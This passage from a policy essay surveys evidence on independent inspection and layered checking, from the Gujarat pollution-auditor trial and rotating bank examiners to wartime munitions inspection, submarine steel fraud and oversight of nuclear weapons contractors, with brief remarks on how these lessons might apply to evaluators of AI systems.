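The strongest field evidence on how to organise outside inspection comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years to change how auditors of industrial plants were assigned and paid (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

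Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential had needed a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid a private auditor, who was supposed to visit in three seasons, measure air and water pollution, and send a report to the plant and the regulator. As safeguards, auditors had to requalify every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years running, and could lose their licence for false reports.

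These safeguards did little. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but measuring everything properly cost around 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the trial, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the readings. The regulator thought the reports useless and gave them only a cursory review. Industry asked the courts to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator did nothing with them.

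The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned about half to a new system and left the rest under the old one. In the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them from a central pool. The fee was 45,000 rupees whatever the auditor reported, which was enough to cover the work and a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced "back-checks" on a random 20 per cent of readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same spots, usually within a couple of weeks.

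In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter received 40,000 and the least accurate quarter received 35,000. The average fee stayed the same.

To measure honesty under the old system, the researchers also back-checked some of its plants near the end of the trial, without telling the auditors. For particulates (soot and dust) from boiler chimneys, auditors had reported 93 per cent of plants as within the legal limit, but the back-checks found 59 per cent over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the back-check readings. If plants had been running just under the limit, the back-check readings would have clustered there too. Auditors also reported some plants as much dirtier than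 they were, presumably because writing down a figure just under the limit was cheaper than taking a measurement.

Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of readings under the old system falsely showed a plant to be within the limit. The new system cut these false reports by about 80 per cent. Some continued, as 39 per cent of particulate readings still fell just under the limit, whereas back-checks found only 14 per cent there.

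Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more honestly at plants where the new rules applied, so better auditors do not explain the difference.

In a separate survey about six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The overall effect roughly halved when the researchers capped the top 1 per cent of readings, because it was partly due to a few extremely dirty plants under the old system.

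Only the dirtiest plants cleaned up, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This is probably because an honest report put very dirty plants at much greater risk of severe penalties than plants slightly over the limit. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10 per cent of cases when a plant was up to 1.5 times over the limit, but in more than 70 per cent when a plant exceeded ten times the limit.

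The trial tested its reforms as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the reforms depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, however often someone back-checked their results. If auditors were randomly assigned and paid a higher fee but not back-checked, they could keep the extra money and make up the readings as before. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, just when accuracy pay began, which is some separate evidence for that reform, though the researchers did not assign its timing at random.

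The blogger gulzar05 (2015) doubted that anyone needed an expensive trial to show that independent auditors do better than auditors chosen and paid by the firms they audit. He called the old system a straw man and pointed out that some Indian states already used randomly assigned audits for small engineering works such as school buildings. The direction of the result is unsurprising, but the old system resembled the way companies around the world buy audits, and few people would have guessed how large the distortion was or how quickly the same firms would change their behaviour.

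Gujarat adopted the main reforms in 2015. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by the economists' research network, J-PAL, describes software that assigns auditors at random, so that neither auditors nor officials can influence who audits a plant. The new rules also require someone to double-check the auditors' work. J-PAL reports that the trial cut air and water pollutants by 28 per cent, but does not mention that the evidence for air was so weak. The researchers tentatively estimated that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, though they stressed that this rested on strong assumptions. Back-checkers might also begin to collude with auditors if the scheme ran for long enough.

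### State and federal examiners at the same banks

In the United States, a state agency and a federal agency take turns examining many state-chartered banks. Because the law fixes the rotation, a bank in trouble can't arrange for the gentler examiner to come next. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, used this rotation to compare how the two kinds of examiner rated the same bank under the same rules.

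Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. State examiners partly reversed these downgrades by upgrading more often. Under federal examiners, banks also reported lower-quality loans and other assets, lower profits and more capital relative to their risks. Perhaps the federal examiners made them recognise losses they would otherwise have left off the books.

Agarwal and colleagues also found that states whose examiners were more lenient relative to federal ones had higher rates of bank failure and lower repayment of government assistance. This suggests that the state examiners were too lenient, rather than the federal examiners too strict, although these states may differ in other ways that affect their banks.

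In a 2012 draft, Agarwal and colleagues thought capture by the industry could explain some of the differences between states. In the later version, they instead attributed the gap to the weight examiners gave to local economic conditions and, to some extent, to differences in resources. They found no support for the idea that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at banks. An examiner who worries about what a downgrade will do to local borrowers may be just as lenient as a captured one, and rules against taking industry jobs would not address that worry.

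State regulators had reason to care how the authors reached these findings, and their professional association, CSBS (2012), sent the authors comments on the draft. Its letter shows that two of the four worked at Federal Reserve Banks, and the Federal Reserve is one of the federal supervisors in the comparison. This doesn't invalidate the result, which relies on a rotation the authors did not control, but a replication by people outside the system would be useful.

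Alternating between examiners also has drawbacks. According to the 2012 draft, inconsistent oversight can delay corrective action and make banks' operations more variable. A bank that must satisfy a strict examiner one year and a lenient one the next may treat the strict year as bad luck and wait for it to pass. But when two examiners persistently differ on the same bank, their superiors can infer that at least one of them is applying the rules wrongly.

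Bank supervision also offers some evidence on the overcompensation that worried Sagan. *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* (Gopalan, Kalda and Manela, 2021) examines what happened after an American bank regulator closed some of its field offices. The banks those offices had supervised borrowed more, lent more and paid out more cash than similar banks at the same time and place. Nearby supervisors had apparently been restraining the banks rather than making them less careful.

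### Two auditors, one opinion

In a joint audit, two accounting firms examine the same company and sign a single opinion on its accounts. According to *Joint Audit The Bottom Line*, a paper from the International Federation of Accountants, France has since 1984 required joint audits of listed companies that publish consolidated accounts, and Denmark required them of listed companies from 1930 to 2005.

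In *Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2014) used a theoretical model to challenge the usual argument for joint audits, that two auditors are better than one. In the model, when a big firm and a small firm audit together, one can free-ride on the other's work, and their opinion may then rest on less precise evidence than a single auditor would have gathered.

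The effort model in the previous section can also produce this result. Suppose a big firm has a lot to lose from a missed error, with L/c = 0.8, and a small firm has little to lose, with L/c = 0.2. Alone, the big firm would catch 80 per cent of errors. When they work together, the big firm catches about 76 per cent and the small one about 5 per cent. The pair catches 77 per cent, so the client pays two firms for a slightly worse audit. Two big firms would do even worse in the effort model, catching 69 per cent, whereas Deng and colleagues single out the mixed pair as the problem. In both models free-riding can cancel the benefit of a second auditor, but under different conditions.

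The evidence on joint audits is inconclusive. French companies pay higher audit fees than comparable European ones, but different measures of the quality of their audits and accounts give mixed results. *Joint audit series, Part 3*, by Mazars, an accounting firm that stands to gain work from joint audits, acknowledges that researchers have reached conflicting conclusions and that many have studied single effects in isolation. It highlights a 2012 study by Zerni and colleagues, which found that joint audits improved both actual and perceived quality in Sweden, where they were voluntary. Companies that volunteer for a second auditor probably care more than most about getting their accounts right, so the Swedish result is weak evidence of what would happen if a government forced joint audits on companies that didn't want them.

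### How the effort model fares

The effort model correctly predicts that people may check less when someone else is also checking, but it greatly overestimates how much less. In Cymek's experiment with hidden findings, people working alone caught 40 per cent of targets. From that rate, the model predicts that each member of a pair will catch 29 per cent and the pair together 49 per cent. First inspectors actually caught 50 per cent, second inspectors 46 per cent and the pair together 71 per cent.

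The model fits the circuit-board results even less well. People working alone found 85 per cent of the five critical defects. The robot caught about 95 per cent of all defects, so by the model, a partner who cared only about defects that both missed would have eased off until he found about 4 per cent of those the robot missed. People working after the robot found 66 per cent.

The likely reason is that the model's checkers care only about faults that get past everyone. The students had no money at stake, so their effort probably came from wanting to do their own part properly, and a colleague's work doesn't reduce that motive much. They behaved more like the checkers in the traceable version of the model, who suffer for every fault they personally miss. Professional inspectors may have similar pride in their work, but they also have deadlines and other tasks, and people slackened more in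 the experiments that gave them several tasks at once.

There is decent evidence that accountability restores effort. Auditors in Gujarat became much more honest when someone might measure the same chimney a week later, although other parts of the system changed at the same time. Inspectors who went first and knew that a colleague would see their marks were, if anything, more careful than people working alone. None of these researchers compared the same people working alone and in pairs, so the prediction that people who are most careful alone slacken the most remains untested.

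These experiments also provide little evidence about shared blind spots. If the misses in Cymek's first experiment had been unrelated, a first inspector who caught 50 per cent of targets and a second who caught 46 per cent would together have caught about 73 per cent, close to the actual 71 per cent. But every target was found by several participants, so the experiment can't show what happens when some faults are invisible to everyone with the same training.

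### From drug rounds to engineering and AI

A nurse checking a dose can compare it with the prescription, and a second nurse can repeat the whole check in minutes. Some engineering checks are similar, such as measuring whether a bolt is tight enough. Judging whether designers have missed a way their design could fail is different, because the checker has no correct answer to compare it with. The evidence on drug rounds therefore applies best to routine inspection. Its main lesson even there is that two people may not both carry out a check when a rule requires them to.

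The Gujarat reforms depended on being able to take the same measurement twice. A second team could check part of AI evaluators' work in a similar way, by running the same test on the same saved version of a model and comparing results. It would be harder to back-check an evaluator's opinion of whether a company's internal monitoring is good enough. That judgement is more like a bank rating, and the bank data show how far two sets of competent examiners can diverge under identical rules. Embedded evaluators don't yet have agreed rules, so their judgements will probably vary at least as much.

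The plants in Gujarat also faced a regulator that could cut off their electricity. Paying AI evaluators from a central pool might make their reports more honest, but the trial is not evidence that honest reports would change a developer's behaviour if nobody acted on them.

Laboratory sessions lasted an hour or two, and in the mammogram task about one image in ten contained a target. Real screeners may see only three to five cancers in 1,000 cases, and an inspector of reactors or AI systems might go years without seeing a serious fault. Nobody has measured how much less careful a second checker becomes after years in which the first has never been wrong. Airports deal with a related problem by inserting fake images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage, so that screeners regularly have something to find. Anyone in charge of a second check could similarly insert test faults for the checker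 to find.

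## Military factories and shipyards: from wartime inspectors to contractor quality systems

Armies and navies have kept inspectors in private factories for well over a century. Their records show what happens when two groups of inspectors share a site for years under pressure to deliver, and when some of the people being inspected are willing to cheat.

### Two payrolls at an ammunition plant

During the Second World War, the US Army's Ordnance Department relied on private industry to make huge quantities of munitions, according to its official history, *The Ordnance Department* (1960). Much of the ammunition came from government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) plants, such as Lake City in Missouri, which the gunmaker Remington ran for the Army. *The World War II Ordnance Department's Government-Owned Contractor-Operated (GOCO) Industrial Facilities* (Shaffer, Crown and Eliason, 1996) lists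 separate Remington and government employees at the plant, and a fee set per 1,000 rounds. Because this fee rewarded output, the Army needed someone on site who could reject bad rounds.

Workers at Lake City gauged, weighed and visually inspected cartridges, and the plant had a ballistics building for test firing. Frances Brasington, whom Shaffer and colleagues interviewed, worked in inspection during the war and occasionally in packing, so for her, at least, inspection was one job on the line among others.

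At plants that loaded shells and bombs with explosive, the Ordnance Department's own inspector checked both the material and the loading against the contract. Picatinny Arsenal's *Reserve Officers' Loading Plant Course* taught that everything the contractor wrote to the contracting officer, the official in charge of the contract, had to go through the inspector in triplicate. This kept the inspector well informed, but a company that wanted to complain about him had to give him the complaint.

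Company and Army inspections overlapped most at the end of production. The company had to confirm that a lot was good before offering it, and the Army had to do the same before accepting it. If both examined every round, the Army paid for the same work twice, since it also covered the contractor's costs.

The Ordnance Department reduced this duplication by sampling. In 1942, engineers from Bell Telephone Laboratories helped it draw up standard tables showing how many items to take from a lot and how many defects to tolerate. Suppose an inspector draws 50 rounds from a large lot and accepts the lot only if all 50 are sound. He will accept about 61 per cent of lots in which 1 per cent of rounds are defective, but only about 8 per cent of lots in which 5 per cent are. The producer then has to sort the rejected lots, so sampling leaves it most of the checking and gives it a strong reason to check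 well.

The armed services also tried to avoid duplicating one another's inspections. Under the 1960 *Armed Services Procurement Regulations*, a department that used another's inspectors had to accept their findings. A factory that supplied both the Army and the Navy could then deal with one set of inspectors, though a mistake by those inspectors would affect both customers.

Britain had a similar argument about its Royal Ordnance Factories, where a parliamentary committee wanted to abolish duplicate inspection. The MP Austen Albu called the duplication a "serious waste of public money" (Hansard, 1953). A committee of inquiry recommended savings in inspection staff, and the government adopted nearly all of them. But the minister told Parliament that the inquiry had revealed no "actual duplication", meaning two people doing the same work (Hansard, 1954). Both men may have been right, since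 a factory can have more inspectors than it needs even if no two of them do the same check.

Government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) plants continued to operate after the war. The propellant plant at Radford, for example, has operated since 1942, according to *History of the Ammunition Industrial Base*. Responsibility within the government also became complicated, and Gongola (1976) studied the roles and relationships of the agencies that administered the Army's ammunition contracts.

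### Defective engines at Lockland

Wright Aeronautical, part of the Curtiss-Wright company, made aircraft engines at a factory in Lockland, near Cincinnati. Once production was substantial, the Army Air Forces gave the plant an "A" rating for inspection. The company then became mainly responsible for checking engines, and the Army kept only a small staff to make spot checks. Air Technical Service Command's *Case History of R-2600 Engine Project Lockland Investigation* (1945) quotes testimony that the Army awarded the rating when a very capable man ran the company's inspection department. He left soon afterwards, but the plant kept its rating.

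In January 1943, some of the Army's inspectors at Lockland complained to the Truman Committee, a Senate committee that investigated war production. HistoryNet recounts that they told Truman they had been encouraged to ignore proper inspection procedures. The company and the Army Air Forces investigated and found little wrong. The committee then took 1,300 pages of testimony.

The Truman Committee, in a report summarised in TIME's *Truman v. a Giant* (1943), accused Wright of getting the government to accept defective material by falsifying tests, destroying records and forging inspection reports. More than a quarter of the engines had consistently failed in at least one major part during a three-hour test run. The Army had transferred inspectors who refused to accept material they knew to be faulty, and had threatened to transfer others if they would not accept engines that leaked petrol.

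One Army inspector recalled objecting to rough bearings and being told that "during war time we couldn't be too choosey". The U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Special Committee to Investigate the National Defense Program* also recounts testimony that plant managers deliberately mislaid the paperwork identifying bad parts so they could pass them off as usable. Some Army officials considered it "insubordination" to write to elected politicians about such problems.

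The inspectors on the floor had found many of the faults, but their superiors had overruled them, so the problem was not slackening by the inspectors. A second inspector's refusal gives little protection if his chief can overrule it, because the producer then needs only one approval from the government side and can keep asking until it gets it.

Even an account from inside Wright supports this. *Lockland Investigation* (sithomas, 2023), a post on an engine-history forum, quotes a letter by Arthur Nutt, a Wright engineer. Nutt wrote that an Army inspector had rejected a small gear over a spot of acid, and that a foreman had then taken it to the chief Army inspector, who accepted it without question. He said the first inspector, who had been transferred after repeated trouble, had complained to his congressman out of resentment. Nutt thought the committee's report was designed to make Truman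 vice-president. He had an obvious interest and was repeating part of this second-hand, but he evidently saw nothing odd in going over an inspector's head.

The Army's second inquiry found more problems than the first. An interim report of 11 April 1943 described the appearance of many parts of the plant as a disgrace to the company and the Air Forces. Another, six days later, reported "unsafe material" in engines that were ready to ship. William Knudsen, the general in charge of the inquiry, nevertheless concluded that although inspection had been careless, the evidence did not support the belief that many defective engines had left the factory. The Truman Committee called this "wishful thinking" and objected that Knudsen had investigated only after the committee had drawn attention to the worst failures.

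The Army cut the plant's rating to B on 22 April and doubled how long each new engine had to run before delivery, restoring the original requirement. When inspectors rechecked the spare parts, they found about 30 per cent outside the tolerances on the drawings.

| 1943 | Engines planned | Engines completed |
|---|---|---|
| April | 1,800 | 1,481 |
| May | 1,700 | 829 |

The May shortfall alone would have supplied engines for more than 400 twin-engined B-25 bombers. TIME later reported that production had fallen 85 per cent from its March peak, amid rumours that the committee had terrified inspectors across the industry. The general responsible told Wright that the standard for an acceptable engine hadn't changed, and an Army inspector at the plant accused the company of stalling. But inspectors can apply the same standard much more strictly after seeing colleagues blamed for leniency.

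It is hard to say how dangerous the engines were. The Navy's aviation chief thought the loss of output was out of proportion to the irregularities, since the engines were performing well in the Pacific. According to Air Technical Service Command, the Army later traced engines built between January and April 1943 and found that they had flown for an average of 669 hours, which it judged satisfactory. But the Army was reviewing its own record, and an average can hide a few engines that failed early and killed a crew. Both sides may have been partly right. Designers usually leave some margin in a tolerance, so many parts outside it will work, but an inspector who starts accepting them has no clear point at which to stop.

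A press clipping that Rohan (1944) sent to Truman reports that a court-martial convicted three Army officers, Frank Greulich, Walter Ryan and William Bruckmann, of neglect of duty over the failure and sentenced them to dismissal. The court cleared them of perjury and conspiracy to defraud. Greulich had been the chief inspection officer for the Air Forces' procurement command, and Bruckmann the resident officer at Lockland. The Cincinnati Enquirer reported that their neglect covered the year to 30 March 1943.

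The Justice Department sued Wright and eight of its officers for damages. Guy Vaughan, the head of Curtiss-Wright, denied that Wright had ever sold products "known to the company" to contain defective parts. The Under Secretary of War also denied that any engines "known to be defective" had gone into service. Both denials covered only known defects, but much of the complaint was about engines that the company had not properly tested.

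A shortage of skilled staff was another cause. General Echols, who was responsible for aircraft procurement, wrote in July 1943 that every rapidly expanding aircraft plant had trouble finding enough trained inspectors. The "A" rating had offered a way round this shortage, but it made the Army depend on the company's inspectors, who were scarce for the same reason.

### Faked steel tests at the Irvin Works

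In March 1943, the Truman Committee released statements by employees of the steelmaker Carnegie-Illinois, a subsidiary of US Steel. The employees described faking the strength and chemical analysis of steel plate for the Navy, merchant ships and America's allies, according to the wire report *U.S. Steel Tests*. The plate came from the company's Irvin Works near Pittsburgh. J. Lester Perry, Carnegie-Illinois's president, testified that higher management had not been involved.

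The results of these tests are much easier to fake than the finish on a bearing. To measure tensile strength, a technician cuts a strip from the plate, pulls it apart in a machine and records the force. An inspector who arrives later can see the broken strip and the recorded force, but cannot tell how strong the plate is by looking at it.

A grand jury indicted the company in May 1943. *Steel Company Charged* reports that it was accused of concealing and destroying records of its control tests. The destruction allegedly took place on the night of 17 March. A year later, a federal jury in Pittsburgh acquitted the company of falsely certifying tests. The judge directed an acquittal on the charge of destroying records because the government couldn't produce evidence connecting the company with the destruction.

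In a statement after the verdict, Carnegie-Illinois Steel said no witness had testified that it had supplied defective plate. At the trial, the company had traced the steel in each disputed case to its batch and offered evidence that all of it had passed proper tests. Perry described any irregularities in the reports as "relatively unimportant variations from the specifications".

The acquittal settled the criminal charges, and no court held the company responsible, but Perry's defence left open whether individual employees had written down false figures. He may have been right that the plate was good enough. But the specification was the customer's to set, and a shipbuilder who receives a false figure cannot decide whether the variation matters for his ship.

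The committee's staff had found a precedent in an 1894 inquiry into armour plate for the Navy, which they summarised in a memorandum, *Investigation of Carnegie Steel Company by House Naval Affairs Committee*. Carnegie employees had secretly stretched specimens before testing to make them appear stronger, and had replaced the government inspectors' chosen specimens with pieces of other plates. They had also manipulated the testing machine on the superintendent's orders. They substantially admitted all this, but the company's superintendents still maintained that every plate met the specification. The Navy's inspectors had been on site and had chosen the samples themselves, but had not kept hold of them until the test.

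### Inspecting the producer's system

After the war, weapons became too complicated for government inspectors to judge by examining the finished product. The kind of measurement used to check a shell case couldn't show whether the solder in a missile's guidance unit would survive a launch. The military increasingly checked how contractors controlled their own work instead.

The standard MIL-Q-9858, issued in 1959, required contractors to run a documented quality programme covering purchasing, manufacturing, testing, the accuracy of measuring instruments and the correction of repeated faults. Government representatives could review the programme and disapprove procedures that didn't work. For simpler products, the military used a less demanding standard that dealt mainly with inspection. Its 1963 version, the Department of Defense's *Inspection System Requirements*, let contractors follow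 all or part of MIL-Q-9858 instead, provided the government did not have to pay more.

The Lockland rating had rested on a similar idea, but with much less to support it. The Army had trusted the company partly because of one man, so it had to reconsider when he left. Under a written system, his successor should follow the same procedures, and a government auditor should be able to see if he doesn't. The two checks also came to cover different things, since the contractor examined the product and the government examined the contractor's methods. But an auditor can find every procedure in place, every instrument calibrated and every form complete in a factory where somebody is inventing the numbers.

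In 1994, Defence Secretary William Perry told the armed services to prefer commercial standards to military ones wherever they could. The Pentagon cancelled MIL-Q-9858 in 1996, and contractors mostly moved to the international ISO 9000 standards and their aerospace equivalent, AS9100. Companies pay private certification bodies to audit them against these standards. These bodies added another check, but they have the incentive problem that Duflo and colleagues later measured among auditors in Gujarat.

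The Defense Contract Management Agency (DCMA), a separate agency since 2000, now does much of the government's checking at contractors' plants. Its staff review procedures, inspect selected products, watch some tests and accept finished goods. Procurement rules make the contractor responsible for offering only goods that meet the contract, so DCMA concentrates on the work it considers riskiest. When it finds a problem, it can issue a corrective action request. It can also take serious problems to the company's senior management and seek contractual remedies.

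This approach can also leave large gaps. In 2013, the Pentagon's Inspector General reported on quality at Lockheed Martin and five other companies making the F-35 fighter. The Inspector General's auditors made 363 findings, covering 719 separate issues, even though private certifiers, the producers' quality departments and government staff were already at work there. They also concluded that the F-35 programme office had not ensured that DCMA provided adequate oversight. The findings were departures from the contract or the AS9100 standard, so their number doesn't measure how many aircraft had dangerous defects.

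### SUBSAFE after the Thresher

On 10 April 1963, the American submarine *Thresher* sank during a deep dive off New England, killing all 129 people on board. The Navy's court of inquiry thought a pipe joint in the engine room had probably failed and let in water, though some later investigators have disputed this. The submarine lost power, and the crew could not blow enough water out of the ballast tanks to surface.

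Before the dive, a shipyard had used ultrasound to test 145 of *Thresher*'s silver-brazed pipe joints, which were made by filling the gap between pipes with molten silver alloy. About 14 per cent fell below standard. The submarine had roughly 3,000 such joints exposed to sea pressure, so if the sample was typical, more than 400 were substandard. The yard did not test the rest before the submarine went to sea. As at Lockland, nobody with the power to stop the work acted on the information.

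The Navy set up its submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, later that year. It covers only the parts of a submarine that keep the sea out and allow it to surface after flooding. For these parts, the Navy demands objective quality evidence, meaning a verifiable statement about quality based on observations, measurements or tests. For a welded joint, the Navy accepts a signed record of the material, procedure and test result, but not an experienced welder's assurance that the joint is sound.

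The Navy also separates three kinds of authority. The programme manager is responsible for cost, schedule and delivery. An independent technical authority decides which designs and repairs are acceptable, and a safety and quality authority verifies compliance and runs the audits. Suppose that three weeks before a submarine is due to sail, a shipyard finds that the record for a hull valve is missing. The programme manager can test the valve in place instead of replacing it, but only if the technical authority agrees that the test is good enough. Otherwise, the manager must choose from the options the technical authority will accept, even if all of them delay the submarine.

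Requiring more than one approval causes delay, which the Navy limits by applying these rules to only a small part of the submarine. It also audits individual submarines before certification, as well as the shipyards and offices that work on them.

Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told Congress in 2003 that the Navy had lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963, and only one since SUBSAFE began. That submarine, *Scorpion*, sank in 1968 and was not SUBSAFE certified. The record is impressive, but it can't show how much of the improvement came from the programme or how close the fleet has come to another loss. Submarine design, training and navigation also improved, and most of the earlier losses involved much more primitive vessels. The case of one of the fleet's steel suppliers also suggests that some of the evidence behind the certificates was false.

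### Thirty years of false results at Bradken

A foundry in Tacoma, Washington, which the Australian company Bradken bought in 2008, cast steel hull parts for the two shipyards that build the Navy's nuclear submarines. From 1985 to 2017, the foundry's metallurgist, Elaine Thomas, falsified strength and toughness test results for more than 240 batches of steel, about half of what the foundry made for the Navy.

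Toughness is a metal's ability to absorb a blow without cracking. The foundry measured it by swinging a heavy pendulum into a notched, chilled sample and recording the energy needed to break the sample. Thomas changed failing results to passing ones. She told investigators she had done so in some cases because she thought the Navy's requirement to test at −100°F (about −73°C) was "stupid".

In 2017, another laboratory employee noticed altered test cards. Prosecutors said they had no evidence that Bradken's management had known before then. But they accused the company of misleading the Navy afterwards by disclosing discrepancies while suggesting that fraud had not caused them. Bradken accepted responsibility in an agreement that deferred prosecution, and paid $10.9 million in 2020. Thomas pleaded guilty to fraud in 2021, and a judge sentenced her to 30 months in prison and a $50,000 fine.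 Her lawyer said that she had never intended to compromise the steel and that the government's tests did not suggest any hull was unsafe.

The foundry had its own quality department, the shipyards checked what they bought from it, and the Navy oversaw the shipyards and demanded objective evidence for the submarines' most important parts. That made at least three layers of checking after the laboratory, but all three relied on figures that the laboratory had produced. Any reviewer who compared Thomas's figure with the specification would find that it passed, so a fourth layer relying on the same figures would not have helped. The evidence could have been verified, but for three decades nobody outside the laboratory verified enough of it to expose her.

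Ordinary use of the submarines was unlikely to reveal the fraud either. Navy steel has to be tough enough to survive a collision or an explosion, which most submarines never experience, so a substandard casting can go its whole working life without visibly failing. Thomas's seniority probably also helped conceal the fraud, because people tend to bring awkward results to the senior metallurgist and accept her explanation.

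Fraud of this kind may still occur in military steel. *Evraz NA refutes report it falsified tests on plate for US military* (Ritenbaugh, 2025) describes a Bloomberg report that workers at a mill in Portland, Oregon, skipped hardness tests on an estimated 12,800 armour plates between 2017 and 2019 and made up the results. According to Bloomberg, the plates were labelled as having passed, and some later showed signs of cracking in Army vehicles. The company denies the claims.

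A small amount of independent testing could have exposed the Bradken fraud much sooner. If a shipyard had sent a sample from one randomly chosen batch a year to another laboratory, and half the batches were falsified, it would have had a 97 per cent chance of testing at least one falsified batch within five years. A retest might not always have given a clear failure, especially where the original result was close to the limit, but a run of unexpectedly low figures should have prompted questions. The shipyard's own inspector would also have had to choose the piece of steel, watch it being cut and carry it to the other laboratory, because Carnegie employees in the 1890s had tampered with specimens left at the mill.

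## Nuclear weapons plants run by contractors

The United States has relied on private companies to make its nuclear weapons since the Second World War, mostly in plants that the government owns and inspects. Officials have loosened their supervision of these companies, tightened it after a scandal, and then faced pressure to loosen it again.

### The management-and-operating contract

In late 1942, the US Army asked the chemical company DuPont to build and run a plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington state, for the Manhattan Project, the programme that developed the atomic bomb. Critics had accused DuPont of profiteering from the First World War, so it took a fee of one dollar. The Army owned the site, reimbursed DuPont's costs and agreed to cover its losses if something went wrong.

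DuPont had little financial reason to be careful, yet its engineers were more cautious than the physicists who reviewed their drawings. They gave the first large reactor about 500 more fuel channels than the physicists' design called for. When the reactor started up in 1944, a by-product of fission absorbed so many neutrons that the reaction died out. DuPont needed the extra channels to run the reactor at full power.

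This arrangement became the management-and-operating contract, which the Department of Energy (DOE) and its weapons agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), still use. As at the Army's ammunition plants, the government owns the site, and a contractor employs nearly everyone who works there. The contractor is often a joint venture that several firms set up to bid for the contract. When a new contractor takes over, most of the workforce stays on, so dismissing a contractor replaces little more than its senior managers.

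A federal field office at each site oversees the contractor. Its staff watch some of the work, help grade the contractor's performance and approve the safety analysis that governs how a nuclear building may operate.

The government reimburses the contractor's costs, so the fee is the contractor's profit. According to *DOE Contracting* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, officials typically judge cost, schedule and technical performance against measurable targets. They use subjective criteria where measurement is impractical, as it often is for safety and quality assurance. A contractor can therefore predict more easily how much of its fee it will lose for a late delivery than for a neglected alarm. The government also covers the contractor's liability to the public for a nuclear accident.

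### The raid on Rocky Flats

Rocky Flats, near Denver, made the plutonium cores of nuclear warheads. The aerospace company Rockwell International had run it since 1975. On 6 June 1989, more than 70 agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided the plant, looking for evidence that Rockwell had illegally stored, burned and dumped hazardous waste.

DOE had its own staff at the plant, and some of its officials already knew about the waste. In a 1986 memo, which the FBI cited in its search warrant application, a DOE official had described some of the plant's waste facilities as plainly illegal. As at Lockland, government employees had noticed the problem but not stopped the work.

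Rockwell sued the government that September. It argued that its contract required it to keep making weapons parts, but that it could not do so legally because it had no lawful place to put waste that was both radioactive and chemically hazardous. A new contractor, EG&G, took over the plant at the start of 1990.

In March 1992, Rockwell pleaded guilty to ten environmental crimes and agreed to pay an $18.5 million fine from its own funds, rather than charging it to the government as an operating cost. The fine was a record for hazardous-waste offences, but critics pointed out that Rockwell had earned more than that in bonuses for running the plant.

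Prosecutors charged no individuals. They believed that DOE had long put weapons production ahead of environmental law, which made it hard to blame Rockwell's employees for practices the department had tolerated. The grand jurors, who had heard evidence for more than two years, wanted to indict both Rockwell employees and DOE officials. When the prosecutor refused, they wrote a report accusing the company and the department of breaking the law together. A congressional subcommittee also criticised the decision not to charge individuals.

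The government had tolerated the practices, which was a good reason to be lenient towards a worker who did as he was told, but not towards the officials who had tolerated them. The settlement spared both. Rockwell's staff could defend themselves by saying that the government had known, and the government's staff by saying that Rockwell had done the work.

Rocky Flats stopped making warhead cores in 1989 and never started again. James Watkins, the energy secretary and a retired admiral, sent groups of inspectors called Tiger Teams to sites across the country, where they reported thousands of shortcomings. In 1995, a task force led by Robert Galvin, the former head of Motorola, complained that the Department of Energy micromanaged its laboratories.

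### Three protesters at Y-12

By 2012, NNSA was again trying to supervise its contractors more lightly. It relied on contractor assurance systems, in which a contractor monitors its own performance and the government checks the monitoring instead of repeating it.

One of the sites using this approach was Y-12, a plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that processes and stores highly enriched uranium. NNSA had divided the plant's security between two companies, which *Guard Scapegoated in the Y-12 Security Debacle*, an article by the campaign group POGO, identifies as B&W Y-12 and WSI-Oak Ridge. B&W ran the plant, including its alarms and cameras, and WSI supplied the guards.

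Early on 28 July 2012, three anti-nuclear protesters, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through three fences and reached the uranium store. They defaced the building with spray paint and blood, and hit its wall with a hammer.

The intruders set off several alarms, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach* (2012). One guard silenced an alarm without looking outside. Another checked the area with a type of camera that the rules did not allow for this purpose, and missed the intruders even though they were in the picture. Guards who heard the hammering assumed it came from maintenance workers, who often turned up unannounced. The first guard to arrive spent a short time on the phone in his vehicle, and said he had noticed the protesters only when they came over to surrender.

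Much of the equipment that should have helped the guards was broken. A fixed camera covering the area had been out of service for about six months. B&W could put off repairing cameras because, unlike Pantex, a sister plant in Texas, it did not class them as critical. Staff tested security devices only by checking that each one sent a signal. On one device, a feature that would probably have detected the protesters as soon as they entered the security zone was not working, and nobody knew how long it had been broken.

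Guards were supposed to make up for broken equipment by going to look when an alarm sounded. But WSI had ended nightly patrols inside buildings and reduced the number of roving patrols after NNSA told it to plan for a smaller budget. NNSA officials justified the reductions partly by pointing to new security technology, even though guards were making up for faults in that technology.

Dividing the work between two contractors had caused trouble before. In 2006, the Inspector General found that gun ports in 90 new concrete barriers at Y-12 were too small for the guards' weapon sights. The guard contractor had information that could have corrected the measurements before construction, but did not pass it to the operating contractor.

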